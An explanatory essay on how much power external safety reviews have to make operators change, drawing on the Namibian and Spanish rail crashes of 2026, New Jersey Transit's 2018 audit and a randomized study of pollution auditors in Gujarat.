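# When an external safety review is an effective check on an operator, and what authority it has to compel change

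## What is an external safety review, and what kinds of authority can stand behind it?

An external safety review is an examination of an organisation's safety by people who neither work for it nor regulate it day to day. Governments, regulators and company boards order such reviews, usually after a serious accident or a change of government. Reviewers have examined railways, nuclear plants, airlines, aircraft makers and, more recently, some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They normally finish with a report and recommendations, and most have no power to do more. Any improvement in safety depends on other people accepting the recommendations, funding the changes and checking later that they were made.

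The *operator* is the organisation that runs the hazardous activity. The *commissioner* is whoever orders the review and sets its scope, members, budget and deadline. In October 2026, for example, Zimbabwe's transport minister, Felix Mhona, commissioned an inquiry by a board of three into an accident on Lake Kariba in which 97 people died. The board has three months, plus one more if needed, and will look at the rules for inland shipping as well as the vessel, allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* reported. A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to set safety rules, inspect and enforce. An *accident investigator* is a public body that establishes causes and recommends changes but usually cannot order them.

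Reviews are easy to confuse with inspections, certification audits and accident investigations, partly because the same engineers may do all of them. A regulator's inspector checks whether the operator is following the rules. Under South Africa's *Railway Safety Act, 2024*, for example, a railway safety inspector may enter a permit holder's premises at any reasonable time, without notice or a warrant, and demand records. A certification auditor compares the operator's arrangements with a written standard before a permit is issued or renewed. An accident investigator tries to find out why one event happened.

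An operator can follow its routine and still be unsafe. On 3 December 2026 Canada's Transportation Safety Board, an accident investigator, reported that a broken rail had caused a freight train to derail a year earlier near Fort Steele, British Columbia, and leak liquefied petroleum gas. NetNewsLedger's *Rail fracture behind B.C. gas train derailment exposes inspection gap* (2026) reports that investigators found a fatigue crack in a part of the rail, on a curve, that nobody routinely inspected. A review that checked only whether the railway had followed its inspection routine would have missed the crack.

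A review can address the broader question of whether the operator manages its risks well enough, and even whether the rules and the regulator are adequate. It has no standard form, and whoever commissions it sets the reviewers' question in writing.

### From finding to safer operation

Between a reviewer noticing a fault and an engineer putting it right lie six steps, and a review can fail at any of them.

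Reviewers who have no legal power to demand evidence see only what the operator chooses to show them, and they may never learn what they missed. Their findings also depend heavily on the scope and time the commissioner gives them. If the scope covers only the track, they will not examine the dispatchers' shifts, and if they have only a few weeks, they will favour whatever is quickest to establish.

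Next, somebody has to publish. South Africa's legislators left this step largely in a minister's hands. Under section 51 of their Act, the minister appoints an independent investigator for major accidents, but the investigator may not publish anything without the minister's authorisation, unless publication is demonstrably in the interests of justice or of the public. The minister must publish the final report without undue delay, in whatever manner the minister sees fit. (Section 51 had not come into force when most of the Act's enforcement powers did, in August 2025.)

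After a finding is published, someone with the authority to act on it must still decide what to do. This step can easily fail if the only response is a promise to consider the matter, with no date for a decision.

A railway that accepts a recommendation to replace worn track then needs money for the rails, and it may have to buy them through a state tender, which can take years. Namibia's state tender board advertised for rails and track parts in September 2023. *Namibia Tender Board Loses Rail Court Case* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported that the contract, worth an estimated N$479 million (about US$28 million), still had no confirmed winner after a High Court ruling on 13 November 2026. That tender was for new and upgraded lines and was unrelated to a safety review.

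*Verification* comes last. It is a check by someone other than the operator that the operator made the change and that the change works. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates accidents, noted in *Derailment and collision due to failed axle* that the national rail regulator expects operators to keep monitoring the risks in their registers and the adequacy of their controls. This is sound practice, but it isn't verification, because the operator is checking its own work. Reviewers are badly placed to do the checking because most of them have finished their work by then. In South Africa's scheme, for example, the investigator's mandate ends on the day the final report reaches the minister.

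### Five levels of authority

Whether a finding gets through the later steps depends on the authority behind it, which varies in strength. The five levels below are a convenient way to sort cases, not an established theory, and some real arrangements fall between two levels.

In an invented example, reviewers of a commuter railway open forty trackside cabinets and find badly worn contacts in six of the relays inside. These relays are electrical switches that hold a signal at red while a train occupies the track beyond it. A worn contact can stick, and the signal may then show green to a second train. The reviewers recommend that the railway replace all 900 relays of that type within a year.

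If the recommendation is *advice*, the railway can choose whether to follow it. It may well replace the relays, since its own engineers don't want a collision either. It may also file the report and do nothing, and people outside the railway may never find out which it did.

Under a *duty to respond*, the railway must say publicly, by a legal deadline, whether it accepts the recommendation and why. It can still refuse. Suppose its managers answer that a new signalling system will make the relays redundant in four years. Outsiders can then reply that six bad relays in forty would mean about 135 across the network, if the sample is representative, and that four years is a long time to keep relying on them.

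*Adoption* is a decision by someone with authority over the operator, such as its board or minister, to carry out the recommendation. A railway's board, for example, approves the money and tells the chief engineer to start. If the railway is well run, that may be enough. But whoever adopts a recommendation can also drop or delay it. A new board, or the same board in a bad financial year, can extend a one-year deadline to five years without breaking any law.

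An *enforceable order* is an instruction from a regulator or court that the recipient can be punished for ignoring. A South African inspector who saw the relays could send the railway a written report and give it a reasonable opportunity to answer. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the inspector could issue a directive saying what the railway must do and by when. If the danger was imminent, the inspector could skip the report and issue the directive after speaking to whoever was in charge. An operator that disobeys commits an offence, for which a court can impose a fine or up to 15 years in prison, unless an appeal is still open or the regulator chooses a compliance notice or penalty instead of prosecution.

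A *condition of operation* is a requirement that the operator must meet before an activity may start, continue or resume. For example, a railway may be barred from running trains past certain signals until it has replaced the relays and an independent tester has signed for the work. The railway loses fares every day it delays meeting the condition, whereas it could keep running trains while officials tried to enforce an order. The Parliament of South Africa gave its railway regulator this power through safety permits, but suspending a permit is slow. The regulator must first serve a notice to comply, wait for the operator to miss the deadline, invite submissions, and then give at least 30 days' warning. An inspector's directive can restrict or stop an operation sooner.

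Giving reviewers more power to compel change is not always better, because their mistakes can then do more harm. If the reviewers have misjudged the relays but their recommendation is only advice, the railway's engineers can point out the error with little disruption. Closing the line because of a mistaken finding would push thousands of passengers onto the roads, which are generally more dangerous than trains.

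### Power to obtain evidence, power to compel change

All five levels concern change. The power to obtain evidence is a separate matter, and a review can have either without the other.

In Namibia, a commission of inquiry into railway safety can compel witnesses to give evidence but cannot order the operator to change. Under section 11 of the Parliament of Namibia's *National Transport Services Holding Company Act, 1998*, anyone who thinks that the state railway company has failed to meet a safety standard may complain in writing to the transport minister. The company has 14 days to reply, and its reply goes to the minister rather than the public. The minister then dismisses the complaint or appoints a commission of inquiry, which can summon witnesses, question them on oath and call for documents. A witness who ignores the summons risks a fine of up to N$2,000, six months in prison, or both.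 The commission can only recommend action to the minister, who makes the decision and, if satisfied that the company fell short, must direct it to comply by a set date.

The minister, by contrast, may issue written directions under section 13 on maintenance standards, and on anything else reasonably necessary for a safe railway, without holding an inquiry. It is harder for the minister to know what to direct. Section 9 entitles the minister to information from the company, but the minister must specify in writing which information, and a minister who is unaware of a weak bridge will not think to ask about it.

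### TransNamib and the borrowed regulator

The company is TransNamib, which manages Namibia's railway. On 1 March 2026, after heavy rain in the south of the country, a luxury train owned by the private company Rovos Rail derailed at Naute, where the last span of a bridge had washed away. TimesLIVE's *Rovos Rail train driver and Namibian colleague die in faulty bridge crash* (2026) reported that the crash killed the driver and a Namibian pilot who was there to help him navigate the line.

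Namibia has no dedicated rail safety regulator, so the operator, TransNamib, commissioned the review itself and appointed South Africa's regulator to conduct it, according to The Namibian's *TransNamib rail safety review backs reforms after Rovos derailment*. The regulator was to examine operational, technical, organisational and human factors, which makes its work closer to an external safety review than to a search for the cause alone. By early June its chief executive had presented the findings to TransNamib's board, its managers and the transport workers' union. TransNamib undertook to study the report and incorporate the recommendations it deemed applicable. Railways Africa's *TransNamib Reviews Findings on Fatal Rovos Rail Derailment* reported that undertaking but none of the recommendations.

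The regulator that reviewed TransNamib could not make the operator act on its findings. It can stop a railway operation in its own country, but its permits and directives have no force in Namibia, where it was working by invitation and could only give advice.

TransNamib's board could have adopted the recommendations at a single meeting. The transport minister could have pressed the board to do so through *political oversight*, meaning control of a public operator or a regulator by elected or appointed office-holders. The minister could also have used the powers of direction in the 1998 Act. Anyone, including the union, could have lodged a complaint under section 11 to force a decision on whether to hold an inquiry.

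These ministerial directions don't fit neatly into any of the five levels. TransNamib must comply with them, but the sections that create them set no penalty for disobeying, only fines for ignoring a summons, obstructing an inquiry or disclosing a secret direction. If the board refused to comply, the minister would have to rely on the state's shareholding, so the power is closer to adoption than to an enforceable order.

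Under the amended text of the Act, Namibia's transport minister holds the shares in TransNamib, regulates it and looks after its public service obligations. A minister who orders expensive repairs is therefore spending the money of a company whose finances are also the minister's concern. *The New Legal Framework for the Namibian Railways* (Bruzelius, De Paauw and Venter, 2000), written from inside the transport department, explains that the state regulates rail safety through an agreement between TransNamib and the minister, which was also to cover inspections by the ministry. It says that each of the three jobs should ideally belong to a different part of government. At that time, a different minister held the shares.

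Paying for a stronger bridge might also have been difficult. TransNamib alone pays for maintenance, while upgrades to a line's design standard are funded on terms the company agrees with the state. Rebuilding a span to withstand a bigger flood could plausibly count as either. allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026) reported that in August the ministry listed limited budgets, slow law-making and cumbersome procurement among its difficulties.

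Pressure came in October, and it fell on individuals. Smith (2026), in *TransNamib told to act on rail crashes by Friday*, reported that the minister, Veikko Nekundi, had given the board until the end of that week to conclude its internal process over the derailment and another accident, and that an internal document recommended disciplinary proceedings against executives. On 5 November the board, after consulting the minister, placed the chief executive and the executive for engineering on leave pending an independent investigation, stressing that this implied no guilt. The statement, as it appears in Namib Times' *TransNamib CEO and Executive Placed on Precautionary Leave* (2026), does not mention the derailment, so the link is likely but not certain. Soon after the crash, Namibian Sun's *Culpable homicide probe after Rovos derailment* also reported a culpable homicide inquiry. A minister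 can evidently get a board to act, but suspending or even convicting an executive does not strengthen a bridge, and the public cannot learn from either whether TransNamib has carried out what the South Africans recommended.

A standing regulator could send someone to check an operator's safety. According to the Windhoek Observer's *Railway regulator on the cards*, a parliamentary committee has backed a Namibia Railway Safety Regulator that would inspect, audit and investigate, alongside a separate authority to regulate the industry. The newspaper did not report which of the two could order a repair or close a line. If neither could, Namibia would get better evidence about its railway but no new power to compel change.

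## What happens when a new minister or governor orders a review?

Spain already has the standing bodies that Namibia lacks. The State Railway Safety Agency regulates the railways, and a separate body investigates accidents. Even so, after two high-speed crashes killed 115 people in 2026, the government created a third body, a committee of outside experts. The minister who commissioned it had been in the post for twelve days, and a general election was thirteen days away.

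### Adamuz and Urda

On 18 January 2026 a train run by the private company Iryo derailed at Adamuz, in Córdoba province, on the high-speed line between Madrid and Seville. A train run by the state operator Renfe then ran into it. The collision killed 46 people and injured more than a hundred. El País's *La CIAF busca avances en la lenta investigación del siniestro de Adamuz* (2026) gave a broken rail as the likely cause and reported that the investigation was moving more slowly than planned. Adif, the state company that manages the network, is responsible for the rails. The rail unions called a strike after Adamuz and a smaller accident at Gelida, in Barcelona province. They called it off in February, when the transport ministry signed agreements with them on new safety measures, according to El Ideal Gallego's *Transportes vuelve a reunirse con sindicatos ante dos huelgas convocadas* (2026).

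The second crash happened on the same line, at Urda in Toledo province, on 28 October. According to Xataka's *Carlos Cuerpo, ministro de Transportes* (2026), it began with a failure of LZB, the system that monitors the distance between trains and can brake them automatically. Six trains stopped within a few dozen kilometres. When traffic restarted, the control centre at Atocha in Madrid told the driver of a Renfe train to proceed normally, when it should have told the driver to run "on sight", which means slowly enough to stop short of an obstacle. The train hit a stationary Iryo train at 160 to 200 km/h, by the accident investigator's first estimate, and 69 people died.

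The government at first blamed the crash on human error. If the early account is correct, a controller did make a mistake, but it became fatal because the automatic protection was down and nobody else caught the wrong instruction. Accident investigators can establish that sequence. An external safety review is suited to the broader question of whether the railway should have been running trains with such a weak fallback.

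The transport minister, Óscar Puente, tried to answer with his own plan. Libertad Digital's *El sector ferroviario responde a Puente con una huelga* (2026) reported that on 3 November the cabinet approved new software for the control centres, artificial intelligence to supervise the system, and the completion of a more modern train-control system, ERTMS, between Madrid and Seville. Government sources insisted that day that he would neither resign nor lose his job, according to Telecinco's *El comité de empresa de Adif acuerda una huelga* (2026). He then appeared before parliament's standing committee, where members attacked him over maintenance spending. He replied that he had no more money because the state budget had not changed since 2023, and he resigned minutes later. OKDIARIO, an outlet hostile to the government, reported the exchange in *El Gobierno gastará un 50% más en "mantenimiento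 ferroviario* (2026).

Carlos Cuerpo, the economy minister and first deputy prime minister, took over on 4 November. Infobae's *Cuerpo celebra una reunión con maquinistas* (2026) described the arrangement as temporary. Adif's president, the fourth in little more than five years, resigned the same day (Bustos, *Luis Pedro Marco de la Peña deja la presidencia de Adif*, 2026). On 13 November the cabinet appointed Joaquim Hortalà to head Adif and Inmaculada Gutiérrez Carrizo to head Renfe. Hortalà, a state lawyer, had been Renfe's secretary general until July, and Gutiérrez Carrizo, an economist, had been running its international projects arm. Both had also worked for the competition authorities (Infobae, *Joaquim Hortalà i Vallvé presidirá Adif e Inmaculada Gutiérrez Carrizo, Renfe*, 2026). The new leaders of both companies therefore came from inside the system that the committee was about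 to study.

### The committee's terms

Cuerpo announced the committee in a televised election debate on 13 November and said its work could be the start of a cross-party pact on infrastructure. Europa Press' *Cuerpo anuncia que hoy se constituye el comité de expertos ferroviarios* reported an interview three days later in which he promised validation by technicians from outside the ministry, including people from aviation and foreign railways. The official gazette published the legal text, BOE's *Orden TRM/1232/2026, de 16 de noviembre* (2026), on 17 November.

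The first clause makes the committee a working group attached to the minister personally. The second requires it to draw up an action plan for the railway, covering maintenance, reliability and safety, within a week of being constituted. Within three months it must produce a white paper that diagnoses the whole system and makes proposals for the longer term. It must also write any other report requested of it.

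The same clause lets the committee request whatever data it needs from the ministry and the bodies attached to it. It names Adif, which holds the inspection and maintenance records. But it sets no deadline for an answer and no penalty for an inadequate one. The committee may only seek an opinion from a private company such as Iryo, whose trains were involved in both crashes. A Namibian commission of inquiry would have more power to obtain evidence, because it can summon witnesses.

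The minister chairs the committee under the third clause. It has seven to ten other members, including the president of the Colegio de Ingenieros de Caminos, Canales y Puertos, the professional body of Spain's civil engineers. Members must work independently, stay out of matters in which they have a conflict of interest, and keep the content of meetings confidential. The committee must work with the unions, the industry's trade association, the safety agency and the competition authority, whose representatives may attend meetings and speak but not vote.

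The minister appoints the members, but the engineers' college must have proposed at least six of them. This limits the minister's control, because six nominees who agree can carry any decision. They would have six of the eleven votes, including the minister's, if all ten seats were filled, and six of eight if the committee had only seven members. The minister's tie-breaking vote would matter only if the nominees disagreed among themselves.

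So the college has more influence over the committee's conclusions than the minister does, and it isn't neutral either. Its members design, build and manage railways, and Ingenieros.es' *Los ingenieros de Caminos proponen diez medidas para mejorar la seguridad* reported that the college published ten preliminary proposals of its own after Urda. The nominees may well be the best-informed people available, but they are likely to see the railway as civil engineers do, and the Urda crash seems to have started with signalling and a control-room instruction.

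Under clauses five and six, the minister calls the meetings and a ministry civil servant prepares the agenda and keeps the minutes, although a third of the members can also force a meeting. Under clause seven, the minister cannot remove a member merely for being inconvenient. Members leave if they resign, become incapable or no longer meet the requirements for which they were chosen, and only the full committee can revoke an appointment for lack of independence. Infobae's *El presidente del Colegio de Ingenieros de Caminos será vocal del Comité* (2026) confirmed that members receive no salary, so they don't depend on the ministry for income, but this also limits the hours that people with other jobs can give.

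Under clause eight, the committee approves its documents by majority, but they are not binding. Even if the minister votes for a plan, the bodies with legal competence must still adopt each measure before it takes effect. The committee's role is therefore advisory on the five levels of authority. The minister could have its advice adopted quickly, since Adif and Renfe answer to the ministry, but the committee's approval of a plan does not oblige the minister to do so.

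The committee also dissolves once it has drawn up the plan and delivered the white paper. Its members will then have no role in verification unless someone gives them one.

This may not count as an external safety review. The experts can be outsiders, but the chair is the minister whose ministry controls both state companies. The order's preamble also makes that ministry responsible for planning rail investment, so a thorough white paper would have to judge how well the ministry planned, with the minister chairing the discussion.

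### The position in early December

On 29 November the opposition won the election. RTVE's *El PP gana las elecciones y logra con Vox una holgada mayoría* (2026) reports that the conservative Partido Popular took 132 seats, the hard-right Vox 52 and a small Navarrese ally two, for a total of 186, with 176 needed for a majority. Cuerpo's Socialists fell to 116. The outgoing cabinet stays on as a caretaker. The new parliament meets on 23 December, and the earliest possible vote on a new prime minister is on 4 and 5 January, according to Antena 3's *Resultado de las elecciones generales 2026, en directo* (2026).

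Four days after losing the election, Cuerpo chaired a meeting of the committee, which heard that workers had finished rebuilding the track at Urda. The ministry said afterwards that the committee was still drafting the action plan and the white paper, according to RTVE's *El Gobierno confirma el fin de las obras*.

It is unclear whether that makes the plan late. The week runs from the day the committee is constituted, which Cuerpo had said would be 16 November, making the plan due on the 23rd. But on the day of the December meeting, La Voz de Galicia's *El comité asesor para reflotar el ferrocarril solo tendrá siete días* (2026) described the seven days as still to come. The white paper is due in mid-February if the week began on 16 November, or in early March if the newspaper is right. Cuerpo will probably be out of office by either date.

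### What changed without the committee

While the committee was getting started, the government changed the rules separately. On 10 November, during a drivers' strike, the cabinet passed a decree-law, an emergency measure with the force of law that parliament must then ratify. The decree gave drivers and other safety staff an explicit right to stop a train, or refuse to start it, when they see a grave and imminent risk, and protected them against reprisals. Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba un decreto que faculta a maquinistas a parar* (2026) also described confidential channels for reporting hazards. Staff who report their own breach in advance, stop it and cooperate fully with the investigation escape punishment.

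The safety agency also gained new powers of access. Anyone it supervises must now let its staff inspect their premises and equipment. El Derecho's *RD-ley de medidas urgentes para la seguridad operacional en el transporte ferroviario* explained that other railway companies must do the same when an inspection requires it. If a fault lies where one company's train meets another company's track, an inspector can examine both. Because the agency is permanent, it will keep these powers after the committee is gone.

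According to Infobae's *En vigor las medidas de seguridad ferroviaria* (2026), the decree took effect on 11 November, except for stricter rules on counting drivers' working hours. Companies have six months to adapt their rosters to those rules.

On 17 November the ministry signed an agreement with three unions. Adif must study within a month how many staff its control centres need, and must publish temporary speed limits every day. The safety agency must review the training of traffic staff within four months. A joint group will monitor Adif's maintenance plans. Infobae reported that the unions called off a strike in return, while Semaf, the drivers' union, did not sign and kept its own strike date. One of the unions also pointed to newly published guidance on double-checking traffic instructions and on what to do when LZB malfunctions, both directly relevant to the sequence of events at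 Urda.

| Measure | Authority behind it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's action plan | Advice | One week after the committee is constituted |
| Committee's white paper | Advice | Three months after its first session |
| Study of control-centre staffing | Adoption, in an agreement with unions | Mid-December 2026 |
| Review of traffic staff's training | Adoption, in the same agreement | Mid-March 2027 |
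| Right to stop a train; wider access for inspectors | Law | Since 11 November 2026 |
| New count of driving hours | Law | May 2027 |
| Reopening of the line at Urda | Condition of operation, set by the ministry | After tests of the track; no date |

The last row sets the strictest condition, that traffic will resume only after the rebuilt track passes geometric, dynamic and ultrasonic tests. To preserve evidence, the investigating judge also let Adif start rebuilding only on condition that it first list every damaged element and afterwards report every part it replaced. Unlike the expert committee, this local judge had the power to delay the work, even though it was a major national political issue.

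Cuerpo said that his ministry had resolved in a week and a half demands that had been on the table for years. His claim has some merit. Union sources told La Voz de Galicia (*El Gobierno da más poder a los maquinistas en plena tormenta ferroviaria*, 2026) that much of the decree came from the promises made in February, and Semaf called it the first real delivery on them. Puente had been unable or unwilling to deliver in nine months what his successor got through cabinet in six days. But Cuerpo was also facing strikes, an election and the aftermath of 69 more deaths, and any minister might have moved quickly under that pressure. We can't tell from this case how much of the speed was due to the new minister and how much to the crisis that brought him in.

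The unions' role is clearer. They had a written list of promises, knew which ones the ministry had not kept, and could stop the trains. In effect, they did the follow-up that a dissolved committee cannot do. But they are an interested party, and the same package included earlier retirement for some staff and €110 million for air conditioning on trains, neither of which would have prevented the crash at Urda.

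### What became of the recommendations after Angrois

Spain set up a similar working group after a high-speed train derailed in 2013 at Angrois, on the edge of Santiago de Compostela, killing 80 people. Many of the group's recommendations are still pending thirteen years later, according to La Voz de Galicia. A "pending" measure may be one that ministers quietly rejected, one they accepted but never funded, or one that is half built. Ministers had no duty to respond, so they never had to tell the public which of these applied to each recommendation.

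In 2016 the European Union's rail agency concluded that Spain's accident investigator, then called the CIAF, had failed the legal requirement of independence in investigating the Angrois crash, because its members included people tied to a railway company or a track manager. El Español's *Cinco de los siete miembros de la comisión independiente* (2026) found that at the time of the Adamuz crash, five of the investigator's seven members had worked for Renfe or Adif, and the transport ministry still paid them. Past employment doesn't prove bias, and people who understand railways have usually worked for one. But one member asked to be left out of the Adamuz case because his other work might have brought him into contact with companies involved in renewing that stretch of track.

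The government announced an independent replacement in 2024, but the cabinet appointed its president and members only on 7 July 2026, with parliament's backing. The new body took over the Adamuz investigation that month. La Voz de Galicia's *El Gobierno aprueba el nombramiento de presidente y consejeros de la comisión* (2026) reported that it can establish causes, recommend measures and point out corrections. It has no hierarchical superior in the government, which is an improvement on the CIAF, but it was short of staff. Telealmería Noticias' *Aitat busca investigadores tras el accidente en Urda*, citing another outlet, reported that it advertised eight posts, five for investigators, two days after the Urda accident. HeadTopics' *AITAT despliega expertos aéreos y marítimos en la investigación del choque* reported that it later sent aviation and maritime specialists to the crash site.

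A working replacement came ten years after the European criticism, and several ministers held the post in that time. Each could have treated the problem as inherited.

### The audit that the opposition promised

While Puente was still minister, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the Partido Popular's leader, had promised that if he became prime minister he would order an immediate audit of the rail network's safety systems, with results expected "in weeks". It would cover drivers' reports, the places where trains must slow down, and the state of ERTMS, with special attention to the line where the deaths occurred. An emergency declaration and extraordinary spending would follow. Infobae also reported that he had promised to close a line or cut speeds if necessary.

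A prime minister with a majority can do more with a finding than Cuerpo's committee can. The cabinet can release money and appoint the heads of Adif and Renfe, so it could adopt an audit that Feijóo accepted in a single meeting. But Feijóo announced the emergency plan before any audit had been done, and he had already claimed that derailments had risen by 212% since 2018. An auditor who concluded that the network was broadly sound would be contradicting the person who ordered the work. Infobae's account names no auditor and no one to check the results.

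### New Jersey, 2018

Phil Murphy became governor of New Jersey on 16 January 2018 and six days later signed an order for a full audit of New Jersey Transit, the state's bus and rail operator. He had campaigned on its failures. A train had crashed into the terminal at Hoboken in September 2016, killing a woman on the platform, and passengers had put up with years of cancellations. The previous governor belonged to the other party, so Murphy could criticize the operator's condition as harshly as he liked without blaming himself.

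The consulting firm North Highland conducted the review and reported in October, almost nine months later. It said the agency had no proper strategic plan or stable source of money, was slow to hire and buy, and had too few experienced staff. Many of these management faults stem from decisions by the state. They also affect safety, because a railway that cannot hire or buy on time will struggle to install safety equipment on time.

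In December 2018 Murphy signed a law that enlarged the operator's board, called for members with more relevant experience, and strengthened public and legislative oversight. These changes did not all result from the audit. Legislators had held their own hearings after the Hoboken crash, and their bill was already pending when the consultants started.

The year's most urgent safety job was installing positive train control, a system that stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. Congress had ordered railroads to install it by the end of 2018, and extended the deadline to the end of 2020 only for those that met certain milestones. The governor said the operator had done about 12% of the installation when he took office. The operator took trains out of service to fit the equipment and closed its Atlantic City line for months, which infuriated passengers. It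 met the milestones in December 2018 and had the full system running two years later.

Federal law set the deadline, not Murphy's audit, so the operator would have faced it under any governor, and a federal regulator could fine the operator for missing it. Murphy probably contributed by making the job a priority and accepting the cancellations that came with it. An advisory report can help a governor defend such a choice, but most of the installation work for 2018 was under way before this report came out.

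### Why politicians order reviews

Ministers do not order a review after every accident. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan examined events in Britain between 1984 and 2003 that could have led to a public inquiry. Whether ministers called one depended on media attention to the event, the government's popularity, and ministers' short-term interest in avoiding blame.

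This research covers the decision to appoint an inquiry, not the quality of the inquiry itself. A minister who orders a review to relieve short-term political pressure may still choose excellent reviewers, and the faults they find will be just as real. The findings do suggest that ministers call in outsiders where there has been publicity, which is a poor guide to where the danger is. For example, they are unlikely to order a review of a worn-out line on which nobody has yet died.

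A new minister or governor should have less reason than an incumbent to fear bad news about the past, because somebody else is to blame for it. That is the best argument for reviews of this kind. Murphy could publish an unflattering report on New Jersey Transit with little risk to himself, and a minister under Feijóo could do the same with Adif. Cuerpo is a harder case because he was new to the transport ministry but not to the government, and a minister who moves within the same cabinet inherits much of the blame for existing faults. In his interview of 16 November, he denied that the frozen budget had prevented any planned rail investment, less than two weeks after Puente had told parliament that he had no more money to spend.

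New ministers and governors can also replace managers and find money, and in both countries they did so without waiting for the review. Murphy appointed a new executive director within weeks, months before North Highland reported. The Spanish cabinet agreed to raise funding for the rail network by half, to €19 billion over five years, before the committee had issued a plan. Feijóo, too, promised the emergency spending along with the audit that was supposed to justify it. If the largest decisions come first, a review can still influence the details of spending, but it partly serves to justify what has already been decided.

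Some dangers, however, shouldn't wait for a review. Controllers could have sent another train forward on a wrong instruction the day after Urda, and nobody needs a three-month study to require a second person to check such instructions. A good minister would fix that at once and let the reviewers work on slower questions, such as why the fallback was so weak. A one-week action plan gives the reviewers the urgent work, for which they are badly suited. In seven days, unpaid experts can read files and put existing proposals in order (Puente's plan, the unions' list and the college's ten points were all available), but they can't inspect track or watch a control room through a bad night.

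Another weakness is that the new minister or governor controls the review's scope. They have more reason to ask what went wrong before than whether the new team's plans are better. They often appoint the head of the operator and may also influence the regulator, a problem that also arises in nuclear power. A review that covers only the past can be accurate without examining the current managers.

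A review's effect also depends on whether the politician who ordered it stays in office long enough to see it through. Murphy was still in his first term when the operator finished the train-control system. Later reviews of the transit systems in Boston and Washington had a federal regulator or a standing safety body behind them, which did not depend on any one politician staying in office. Spain's ministers have been moving much faster. Of the dated promises in the table, only the committee's action plan and the staffing study fall due before a new government could take over. The unions can press for the rest of their agreement, and the decree remains law unless parliament or a later government undoes it. The white paper has no such protection. It will probably reach a minister from Feijóo's party, who will inherit the chair and the casting vote and may by then have a rival audit's results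 to defend.

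## What do controlled studies show about who should choose, pay and check the reviewers?

TransNamib chose the regulator that reviewed it, and Spain's transport minister chairs the committee studying a railway that his ministry controls. Either review may still be excellent, but it is hard to tell from a single case because nobody knows what a differently chosen reviewer would have found. When hundreds of sites undergo the same kind of check, researchers can compare different ways of choosing, paying and checking the reviewers. The most useful studies are about polluting factories, town budgets and workplace injuries.

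A reviewer whom the operator selects and pays has a reason to soften the report if they want to work for that operator again or attract other operators. The same conflict arises when a company funds its own review panel, as BP did after a 2005 refinery explosion, or when an AI developer pays an outside evaluator. Vannutelli (2022) points out in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* that even honest auditors are likely to unconsciously favour whoever hired them.

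Concern for their reputation sometimes helps keep reviewers honest. *Reputation Effects In The Market Of Certifiers* found that after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, auditors with worse signs of quality lost business. But reputation protects the public only if the reviewers' customers want honesty. *The Market for Liars*, a theoretical paper, describes how a market can split between auditors already known for honesty, who refuse bribes and charge more, and the rest, who accept bribes because refusing would never earn them a reputation for honesty. In another model, by Bouvard and Levy (2018), concern for reputation can lead a certifier to provide worse information. Competition between certifiers reduces the problem if each seller can use only one of them, and worsens it if sellers can collect several certificates.

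### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered yearly audits by outside firms of the plants most likely to pollute, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

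The court had added safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (US$480) on average for an audit that should have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. The board distrusted the reports and barely used them.

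Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test an alternative (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The test covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 240 plants to keep the old system and 233 to use a new one for the audit years 2009 and 2010.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit. The auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not where it would happen.

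In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant they subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the re-checks, a measure of how widely readings vary. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. Readings that matched the re-checks exactly scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

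Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where a plant would pass without its reading looking implausibly low. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

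| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the re-checks under the old system found 56% of readings within the limits, and the auditors' reports overstated that share by 29 percentage points. The new system cut the overstatement by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the table shows, but the reports became far more useful to a regulator.

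About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the paper found no statistically clear change in air pollution. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the 0.21 estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were real.

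The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. These plants also faced the greatest risk of punishment. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour where an enforceable order was likely to follow. This gives little reason to expect the same effect from equally honest reports that can lead only to advice.

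### Which part of the package worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, and had too few plants to test them separately. They can therefore attribute the effect to the three changes combined, but can't say how much each contributed. They also argue that some of the changes would do little alone. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could just keep a higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant.

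There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect of its own. The pollution they reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, just when the payments began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. The evidence for re-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked at an old-system plant became more accurate at other old-system plants, perhaps because they realised that it could happen again.

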